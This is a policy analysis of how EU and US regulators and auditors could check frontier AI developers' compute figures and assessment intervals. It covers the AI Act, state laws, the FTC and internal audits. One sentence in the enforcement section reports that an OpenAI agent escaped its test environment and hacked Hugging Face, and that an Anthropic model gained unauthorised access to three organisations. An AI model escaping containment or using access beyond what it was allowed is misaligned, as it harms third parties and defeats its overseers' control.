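The Act counts raw training compute. It treats better algorithms mainly as a reason for the Commission to change the compute thresholds. An official checking an effective-compute interval must therefore work out the effective-compute multiple from separate pieces of information.

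### Notification at 10^25 FLOP

If a developer uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale danger specific to the most advanced models. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how the Commission interprets this duty. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

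Developers allocate computing resources before they start the main pre-training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute beforehand. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period starts then. The Office should therefore learn approximately how much compute a frontier model will use before training is far along. The notification gives the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describes the method behind it. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, but it still has to notify. If it doesn't, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the developer.

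The notified figure has two weaknesses for checking an interval. It is often a forecast, and the actual run may be larger or smaller. And a developer that expects to stay below the threshold but crosses it late, for example during post-training, may report a total only slightly above 10^25 while training continues.

The Commission also considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and counts everything the developer later builds from that run as the same model. An upgrade without new pre-training would not normally require a new notification, however much the model improves. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties began. If Anthropic built it from the pre-training run for Opus 4, which came out in May, the Commission would treat the two as one model that predates the duties, and Anthropic would have until August 2027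 to comply.

The Office may never learn of some models, because the Act's definition leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A developer that trained a very large model only for its own staff might have no duty to notify the Office, even though Anthropic's old interval applied to internal models too.

### What the Commission counts as training compute

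The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. It settles several points on which industry and researchers disagree:

- Synthetic data. Developers count the compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, including data they threw away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts all 100. Erben and colleagues would have left this compute out.
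- Combined models. Developers count the compute behind all the networks they merge, as the Frontier Model Forum proposed, and not just the largest.
- Distillation. Developers need not count the compute that went into training the teacher model.
- Auxiliary models. They may also leave out the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.
- Research. They may leave out experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them, even if the result is a more efficient training method.

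Under the rule on research, a developer can increase its effective compute without the increase appearing in any figure it reports. Suppose it spends 10^25 FLOP on experiments, finds a way to double its efficiency, and trains the next model with as much compute as the last. It reports the same total for both models, but effective compute has doubled. Distillation has a similar effect, because a small student model can gain a lot from a teacher whose training compute doesn't count.

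The rule also changes at the threshold. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. Suppose a baseline model used 6 × 10^24 FLOP for updates and 2 × 10^24 to generate private data, and its successor used three times as much of each. The developer could document 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the baseline, which leaves out data generation, and 2.4 × 10^25 for the successor, which includes it. The documented compute would then increase fourfold, although the actual compute only tripled. This should seldom affect the leading developers, whose recent models are mostly well above the threshold.

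Developers may estimate compute by any method. The guidelines describe the same two methods that outsiders use, but developers know the inputs. Developers count every operation equally, whatever number format the chips used. The estimate must, in the developer's best judgement, be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and the developer should document its assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers may have to estimate compute before training ends.

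### Whether the documentation can show a fourfold change

Article 53 and Annex XI require developers to keep technical documentation on each model, including its training compute, and to give it to the Office on request. The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's Code of Practice sets out what developers who follow the Code record. The Office gets more precise figures than the national authorities that supervise AI products.

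| Item | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure |
| Training time | Days and chip-days, one significant figure each | A range, such as 3 to 6 months |

Two significant figures are enough to show a fourfold change in training compute. If the form lists 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the baseline and 4.0 × 10^25 for the new model, and rounding is the only source of error, the true ratio is between about 3.8 and 4.1. Reporting only the order of magnitude is not enough, since 2 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 could both appear as 10^25.

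Measurement error matters much more than rounding. With a 30% margin of error on each total, a reported ratio of 4 is inconclusive, but once training is over, a developer with good records should be able to estimate both totals much more accurately. If both were accurate to within 5%, the true ratio would lie between 3.6 and 4.4. In a close case, an official should therefore ask how the developer measured each total and whether it used the same method for both.

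The other entries let the Office check the total. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released before these rules applied, the form would list 4.1 × 10^11 parameters and 1.6 × 10^13 training tokens, which gives 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP by the parameter-based method. It would also list a training time of 1 × 10^6 H100-days, a figure that covers anything from 0.95 to 1.5 million. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit peak speed, that is 3.2 to 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's own total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP fits both results, and the official would have noticed a total half that size.

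This check detects carelessness better than deceit, because the developer supplies all the entries and could falsify them consistently. For mixture-of-experts models, the official would have to obtain the number of active parameters separately, because the form includes only the total.

The form has no field for how efficient the training methods were compared with those used for an earlier model. The Office can therefore use the form to measure growth in training compute fairly well, but not growth in effective compute.

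### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Office can demand the documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether a developer complies with the Act. When it requests items on the form, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, and it can ask only for what is strictly necessary.

An official therefore can't use Article 91 just to find out whether a company kept a voluntary promise. The question has to relate to a duty under the Act. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks. How much a developer lets effective compute grow between assessments is relevant to whether it does this adequately, so the official could ask which model was the baseline, how the company calculated the multiple, and when it finished its tests.

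Article 91 gives the Office a power to obtain information, but it is less clear whether the Office could order new experiments, such as the extra training runs needed to measure the algorithmic multiplier. If a developer never measured the multiplier, it might give the Office only an explanation of why it has no figure.

### Access to the model

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, if the information it has gathered is insufficient or it needs to investigate systemic risks. The Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

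The Commission can ask for source code, model weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, including every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators do. It considers an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous twelve months when judging whether the expert is independent.

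With the weights, the Office could count the model's parameters and, with the code as well, work out how many are active for each token. It could also run identical tests on the new model and the baseline, at matching settings and with its own private questions. It could then compare their performance much more reliably than outsiders who depend on public benchmark scores.

Access to a finished model does not show how long the developer trained it or on how much data. The regulation mentions hosting infrastructure but not training clusters or training logs. Its list of kinds of access is open-ended, but the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a developer might well object if the Office used this power to search its training records. Article 91 looks like the safer way to obtain them. To convert a performance gain into an effective-compute multiple, the Office would still need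 the baseline's scaling curve, which probably only the developer has.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, does not appear to fill this gap. Its recitals describe powers to inspect premises and impose periodic penalties, but those powers concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. The recitals restate that the Commission alone has authority over the models inside these products, but describe no similar right of inspection.

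### Fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers risk a fine if they break the Act's rules on general-purpose models, refuse access for an evaluation, fail to carry out measures the Commission has requested, or give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information.

A developer does not break the Act merely by letting its effective compute grow tenfold between assessments. The Commission would have to show that the delay made its risk assessment inadequate, and the developer could argue that its other tests were enough. If the developer told the Office that the growth was threefold, its position would be weaker, because the Commission would need to prove only that the answer was wrong or misleading. The threat of a fine therefore gives the Office better figures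 than voluntary disclosure would.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each formal request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. A developer that gave a false FLOP figure in September 2026 could face a fine until at least September 2031. Before the Commission decides, the developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.

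These powers are of little use for checking developers' earlier promises. OpenAI dropped its twofold trigger before the Act's duties began. Anthropic kept its fourfold interval until February 2026, so the interval and the duties overlapped for almost seven months. But the Commission has said that from August 2026 it would enforce against developers that were not fully compliant at that time. A company that had exceeded its interval in the autumn of 2025 and then caught up would probably face little risk of enforcement.

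### What signatories of the Code of Practice add

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

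Signing the Code is voluntary. When supervising signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they follow it. Developers that don't sign have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, and may receive more requests for information.

A signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk. The Framework must contain trigger points, at which the company runs lighter evaluations such as automated tests. The Code gives time, training compute and development stages as examples of ways to define them. A company could choose "every fourfold increase in effective compute" or dates alone. It must describe and justify its choice, and the Office receives the unredacted Framework within five business days of its confirmation.

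A company that put a compute multiple in its Framework would be supervised more closely than it was under a voluntary policy. Signatories promise to carry out what their Frameworks describe. At least once a year, they assess their own adherence, including every lapse since the last assessment and the reasons for it. The Code does not expressly require them to send that assessment to the Office, but the Office can ask for it.

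Missing a trigger point would usually mean missing a quick check rather than a full assessment. Signatories carry out a full assessment before they put a model on the market, and again when certain changes undermine their earlier conclusions. They needn't repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. When judging whether the risks are acceptable, they have to include a safety margin for improvements in capability after the tests. Anthropic's sixfold buffer had the same purpose, but the Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be.

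The results go into a Model Report, which the Office normally receives by the time the model reaches the market. The company may leave out only what national security law requires it to. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, but the company must supply an interim version without delay. Several parts of the report bear on effective compute:

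- how the model's architecture, training method and data differ from those of the company's other models on the market;
- changes that materially affect the wider risk landscape, for example scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve models, or new architectures that are much more efficient;
- the techniques and assets the company intends to use over the next six months, and how its future models may differ.

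An official could learn from these passages that the algorithmic multiplier had probably risen, but not by how much. The Code requires only high-level descriptions of the differences between models and of future plans. The examples of efficiency gains also leave out better training data, the larger source of gains in Patel and Han's experiments. They are only examples, so a company might still have to report a big enough gain from data, but it could more easily conclude that it did not have to.

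A signatory must update the Model Report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. Effective compute grows about 3.4-fold in that time at the growth rates Anthropic estimated for compute and algorithms. At that rate, the six-month rule is slightly stricter than the old fourfold interval, but a developer whose effective compute grew faster could go well past fourfold before the next update was due.

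A company can skip the six-month update in three cases. The first is that the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report. The second is that the company will release a more capable model within a month. The third is that the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed, which depends partly on scoring no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences. A company could therefore have trained a much larger model internally and still not have to update its report on the one it sells.

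### No duty to report a multiple

None of these provisions requires a developer to calculate an effective-compute multiple or name the baseline for one, but the Office can obtain most of the inputs to that calculation.

| What a checker needs | What the Office receives or can request | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of both models | Notifications and documentation, to two significant figures | Nothing |
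| The baseline model | Records of key decisions | A name, if the developer gives one |
| Algorithmic multiplier | Descriptions of major efficiency gains, and any internal measurements | Nothing |
| Dates of assessments | Descriptions of evaluations and dated reports | Publication dates |
| Date of crossing the limit | Length of the training run, and compute records | Nothing |

The records of key decisions are probably the most valuable. Signatories must be able to give the Office evidence of the decisions behind their risk assessments, and must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture and evaluations for at least ten years after release. If a company decided that a new model was below the fourfold threshold and needed no assessment, that was surely a key decision. The Office could ask who made it and what figures and method they used. It could then check the calculation even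 if it could not repeat the experiments behind it.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that access of this kind doesn't go far enough. The Office holds developers to standards they partly set themselves, and they don't have to disclose their judgements, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

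The criticism is right about trigger points. A company that picks a tenfold trigger and gives a plausible reason has set itself an easier test than one that picks twofold, and the Code sets no common number to compare them against. But the criticism overstates how much signatories can hide from the Office, because they have to justify their trigger points in writing and keep evidence of key decisions for it. The public has much less access to this information.

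### What the public sees

Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. FLOP totals and efficiency measurements will usually qualify, so an official who confirmed a breach could not simply publish the calculation.

Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information, and they don't have to publish summaries for models they consider similarly safe or safer. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code encourages companies to publish their model documentation but doesn't require it. The Act does require a public summary of the content used for training, but this summary doesn't cover compute.

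The Commission could disclose some figures as part of a formal case, though no outsider can force it to. If it opens proceedings that may lead to a fine, it can disclose information that a company calls secret, provided that it rejects the claim of secrecy or finds an overriding interest in disclosure. The company has a week to object, and the Commission must then issue a reasoned decision before disclosing anything.

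Outsiders can, however, give the Office information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2 December 2026) notes that the Office has launched complaint and whistleblower tools. Someone whose estimates suggested that a developer had far exceeded its interval could submit them, and an employee who knew the actual compute totals could provide much stronger evidence.

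### Enforcement since August 2026

The Office began with a small staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the Office's evaluation unit at 36 people, while *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported a new team of 38.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and the number of recipients as more than 30. The later date is probably when the requests were announced, since *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes the Commission confirming them at a press briefing that day. Some questions were about the safety of the most advanced models, and others were about copyright and transparency. Mätzler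 adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which would cover a question about assessment intervals.

Incidents over the summer then took up much of the Office's attention. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

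In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that requests for information had covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Legal experts disputed whether the Act applied to the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for further details, including how they had changed their risk assessments.

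These accounts give only the subjects of the requests, and none mentions training compute, effective compute or the time between assessments. The Office may have asked about them without saying so. It does not seem to have gone beyond requests so far. In November, The Future Society and other groups were still urging the Commission to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines, in an open letter to EU leaders covered in Uuk's newsletter.

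The same letter notes that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, a weakness that affects all the figures the Office collects. It calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute use. Erben and colleagues had already described options for doing this in their 2025 study for the Commission.

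## What United States authorities can demand

None of the three American state laws on frontier AI requires a developer to report how much compute it used to train a model. The laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a framework contains an assessment interval, the developer is legally required to keep to that interval for as long as it stays in the framework. The federal government had a reporting rule based on training compute, but now relies on voluntary commitments and on its general powers against deceptive business practices.

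| Instrument | Who reports to whom | Training compute | Assessment timing | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers to the public and the Office of Emergency Services | Not required | Not required | Frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers to the public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Not required, but the office can make rules | Not required, but the office can make rules | As in California, plus a list of registered developers |
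| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Developers to the public, state officials and an outside auditor | Open to the auditor if reasonably necessary | Open to the auditor if reasonably necessary | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Companies to the commission | If the commission asks | If the commission asks | Little, unless the commission brings a case |
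| Federal order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Companies to the federal government | Runs above 10^26 FLOP | Not required | Nothing |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | Not in the published deadlines | Not in the published deadlines | Unclear |

### What developers file with the states

The three state laws share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting compute used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI easily exceed.

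*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects. These include the thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer must describe its approach to each subject, but the law doesn't require an assessment interval.

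A developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the release date. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to say when it ran the tests or which earlier model it used for comparison.

Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries could help an official check an interval, because a company's most capable model may be unreleased. But the duty covers only assessments that took place, so a developer that let an internal model reach eight times the baseline's effective compute without assessing it would have nothing to summarise. The public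 can't obtain the summaries through a records request.

The threshold is in raw FLOP, so a model trained with more efficient methods can fall below it. Suppose a developer's baseline took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and it trains a successor from scratch using 9 × 10^25 FLOP and methods that are six times as efficient. The successor's effective compute is 4.5 times the baseline's, but it is not a frontier model under any of the three laws, so the developer can release it without a transparency report.

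Outsiders may not even be able to tell whether a model is covered. Epoch AI's likely range for Claude Opus 4 includes values above and below the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state law's definitions, and it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered.

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office that supervises developers more actively. A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the office's agreement. Large developers must also register, giving their owners, addresses and contacts, and renew the registration every two years.

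The office's power to make rules is more useful for checking an interval. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would facilitate safety and transparency, so it could propose, without a new law, that developers report FLOP totals, baselines and test dates. A developer might challenge such a rule as going beyond the Act's purpose, but rulemaking is probably the quickest way for an American state to obtain compute figures regularly.

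New York's legislators have so far moved towards lighter duties. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, this year's amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The amendment also replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue. The final Act does not require third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

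### The Illinois audits

According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a 2025 version of California's SB 53 would also have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law's registration requirement and whistleblower protections take effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties follow a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

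Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on frameworks, which includes a requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. The audit would therefore cover a fourfold effective-compute interval published in the developer's framework.

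The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. An auditor probably could not reach a conclusion about a compute-based interval without the compute records. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

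The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations. Under this wording, an auditor might reasonably treat a multiple of 4.2 as substantial compliance with a limit of 4 and leave it out of the list of deviations. The auditor also has to explain the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed, which could show a reader whether the auditor examined compute records or relied on interviews.

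The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It can redact trade secrets, so the public will probably see a conclusion without the FLOP figures behind it. State officials may not see the figures either, because the developer only has to give them the redacted version.

### When missing an interval breaks the law

Under the California, New York and Illinois laws, a large developer faces a civil penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. All three laws allow a defence if the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, but this defence does not cover a failure to comply with the framework.

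The difference matters when a developer makes an honest mistake. Suppose its framework promises an assessment at every fourfold increase in effective compute. The developer carefully calculates an increase of 3.5 times, skips the assessment, and says publicly that it kept to the interval. It later finds an error in its records and learns that the true increase was fivefold. Its statement was probably lawful, but it still failed to comply with its framework. If it had known the true figure when it made the statement, it would have broken both the rule on statements and the rule on compliance.

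An interval worded only as an aim, like Google DeepMind's, would be harder to enforce. But the ban on false statements would still apply if the developer claimed to have met the aim and knew it had not.

A developer can also change the interval, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. OpenAI dropped its twofold trigger without explanation in 2025. A large developer could no longer drop a trigger from its statutory framework this way if the change was material. A developer close to its limit could still raise the limit and tell the public up to 30 days later.

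The outcome of a case can also depend on which document counts as the framework. OpenAI, for instance, has both a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework. If an interval appears only in a separate voluntary policy, exceeding it may not breach the statutory framework, but falsely claiming to have kept to it could still violate the broader ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk.

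Anthropic's fourfold interval and California's law were both in force for about eight weeks, from 1 January to 24 February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 dates from that period, but it would be a poor test case even if the policy counted as the company's statutory framework, because Anthropic evaluated the model for dangerous capabilities.

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The laws don't expressly give the attorney general a right to inspect training records, so a case would depend on general investigative powers, evidence obtained in a lawsuit, or information from an employee. California's new whistleblower protections cover reports to the attorney general, but only by staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps the compute logs may fall outside that group and have to rely on the state's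 older whistleblower law.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. None of the laws specifies whether each late assessment, or each day of delay, counts as a separate violation. One maximum fine in California would be about 0.2% of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4. The fine alone would hardly deter a company, but a public finding that it had broken its safety framework might.

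### Triggers that depend on the company's judgement

The framework is a much weaker route for authorities when the company decides for itself whether an assessment is due. If a statutory framework copied the "significantly more capable" trigger from Anthropic's version 3.4, a developer that never judged that its model met the trigger would not have broken the rule, however large the model was.

An attorney general could still win in some circumstances. The company would have failed to comply if internal messages showed that the responsible staff did make the determination and the company ignored it, or if the framework promised a comparison with earlier models and the company skipped it. If the company announced that a model was no more capable than its predecessor while its own tests showed a large gain, the announcement could be a misleading statement.

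The good-faith defence protects a developer only if its statement was also reasonable. A developer that compared the models on two easy benchmarks and ignored twenty harder ones might honestly believe its conclusion and still lose. But if it used a sensible range of tests and set a high threshold for "significantly", a court would have little reason to replace its judgement with an outsider's. The same applies to a compute multiple if the framework lets the developer choose how to calculate it, because the developer could use whichever reasonable method gave the lowest figure.

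State law therefore covers lies, careless claims and broken procedures better than generous judgements. A developer can reduce its legal risk by replacing a number with a judgement, and the laws discourage this only by requiring a published justification.

The duty to publish a transparency report is a partial check because a release triggers it, rather than a finding about capability. If a developer released a new frontier model without assessing it, the report would have no assessment to summarise, and readers would notice. But for a modified version of an existing model, the company again has to judge whether the modification was substantial.

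### What the Federal Trade Commission can compel

The Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can investigate an AI developer without a law specific to AI. In an investigation, it can order a company to produce documents and testimony, and can ask a court to enforce the order.

In October 2026, CBS News reported that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies in a consumer protection investigation. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Neither report mentioned training compute or assessment intervals.

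If a company advertised that it had followed its safety policy, investigators could use the same power to demand the compute records for both models and any calculation of the multiple, since these would bear on whether the claim was deceptive. To prove deception, the commission would also have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to their decisions. That might be plausible if a hospital or bank chose a model partly for its safety record, but it would be harder to show if the claim were a sentence about effective compute deep in a system card.

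The commission's investigations are normally confidential, so it could obtain the figures without outsiders seeing them. It also chooses its own cases. The 2026 demands show that it can compel records from leading developers, but they don't create a regular check on whether developers stay within their intervals.

### The federal reporting rule and its revocation

Federal policy referred to training compute for a little over a year. The Executive Office of the President's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. These reports were not for publication, and companies also had to share the results of their safety tests with the government.

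The threshold was too high to help with most of the promises then in force. Epoch AI estimates that even Gemini 1.0 Ultra used only about half that much compute. A developer could have quadrupled its compute from 2 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 without having to report. The rule would have become more useful as training runs grew, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. At that point, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all still had effective-compute intervals in their policies.

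Trump signed a new order on 2 June 2026. It lets the government examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, Newsday (2026) reported, but developers take part voluntarily. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

A pre-release review could let officials ask how much a model had grown since its last assessment, but it is not publicly known whether they do. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the government was not publishing the framework for these reviews. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, urged Trump to release it.

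### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's name for AI). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe it as a set of voluntary commitments by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies agreed to technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) adds that the Accord leaves room for later legislation.

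The Accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed to some in December, after meeting the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them, naming SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

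By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

Little is known about what the auditors will examine. The deadlines include nothing about training compute or the time between assessments, and no date has been set for finishing an audit. Awkwardly, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards to be audited against. Those standards will be the company's own, so two auditors could apply quite different tests.

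An auditor with a broad contract could still ask for the compute records and check them against the interval the company had promised, while one with a narrow contract might look only at the new technical controls. Publishing the terms of each audit would show how broad it was without revealing anything about a model's size or training methods.

The Accord provides no penalty for a company that misses a deadline, but a company that falsely claimed to have met one could break the state laws on misleading statements or face a federal deception case. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the task force. The commission has the clearest federal power to compel records, but the Accord gives it no new authority to use that power.

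## Auditing a compute disclosure inside the company

An auditor with access to a developer's records can look up most of the figures that outsiders have to estimate. Illinois will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, and six companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026. Neither the law nor the published deadlines explain how to check a compute interval. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that auditors of the leading developers have no generally accepted criteria of any kind.

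An audit of an interval would need seven steps:

1. Fix the baseline model and the date on which its assessment ended.
2. Agree which computation counts.
3. List every training run since then, including those of unreleased models.
4. Recompute the FLOP of both models by two methods.
5. Examine the experiments behind the algorithmic multiplier.
6. Work out when a model crossed the limit.
7. Issue an opinion.

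Take an invented developer that has promised a comprehensive assessment at every fourfold increase in effective compute. Its baseline model took 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP and its new model 7.5 × 10^25, and it puts the multiplier at 1.5:

(7.5 ÷ 3.0) × 1.5 = 3.75

The developer concludes that no assessment is due. But it has left out 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which would bring the new model's total to 9.0 × 10^25:

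(9.0 ÷ 3.0) × 1.5 = 4.5

If the reinforcement learning counts, the developer has exceeded its interval.

### The baseline and the counting rule

The auditor should take the date of the baseline's assessment from the test logs rather than the system card. The logs should also show whether the assessment was comprehensive. Brundage and colleagues suggest reproducing a sample of a company's internal evaluations to confirm that staff ran them as described.

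The auditor and the developer need to write down the counting rule before anyone adds up the totals, or the developer can argue for whichever rule keeps it under the limit. The rule should start from the wording of the promise. Anthropic's old definition referred to the pretrained model, so a developer with the same wording could leave out reinforcement learning, and 3.75 would be the right answer.

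Many promises won't cover such points. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting everything a developer spends to produce the final system, including abandoned branches and the training of teacher models. They worry that a developer can move work outside a narrow rule, and they criticise the Frontier Model Forum's guidance for leaving out the teacher's training. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the compute for training R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek partly distilled into V3.

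The distillation loophole is less serious for an interval audit because the teacher model can also trigger an assessment. Suppose a developer trains an unreleased teacher with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and distils it into a student with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Ignoring better methods, the student's compute is only 1.7 times a baseline of 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, but the teacher's is 6.7 times the baseline. The developer would therefore have to assess the teacher, provided that its promise covers unreleased models.

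Casper and colleagues would let developers exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if they can justify the exemption to an auditor. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety training can also make a model more capable. Their advice seems right for an interval. If the invented developer exempted 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of its reinforcement learning as safety training, its multiple would drop to 3.95, just inside the limit.

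The same rule has to apply to the baseline. If the developer also left reinforcement learning out of the baseline, in the same proportion, the corrected multiple would be 3.75 again. The multiple is 4.5 only if the baseline had no reinforcement learning. The developer is over its limit only if the baseline's reinforcement learning took no more than 3.75 × 10^24 FLOP.

Casper and colleagues would require an itemised report to make these choices visible. For each activity, from preparing data to testing, the developer would describe the purpose, show the calculation and justify any estimate or exemption. An auditor could then spot a missing entry for reinforcement learning more easily than a total that is 17% too low.

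### Listing every training run

The auditor should start from the total chip time to find runs that the developer left off its list. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a cloud customer's total compute is an upper limit on any single job. The same reasoning works inside a company, where the chip time left after subtracting the listed jobs limits the size of any unlisted run.

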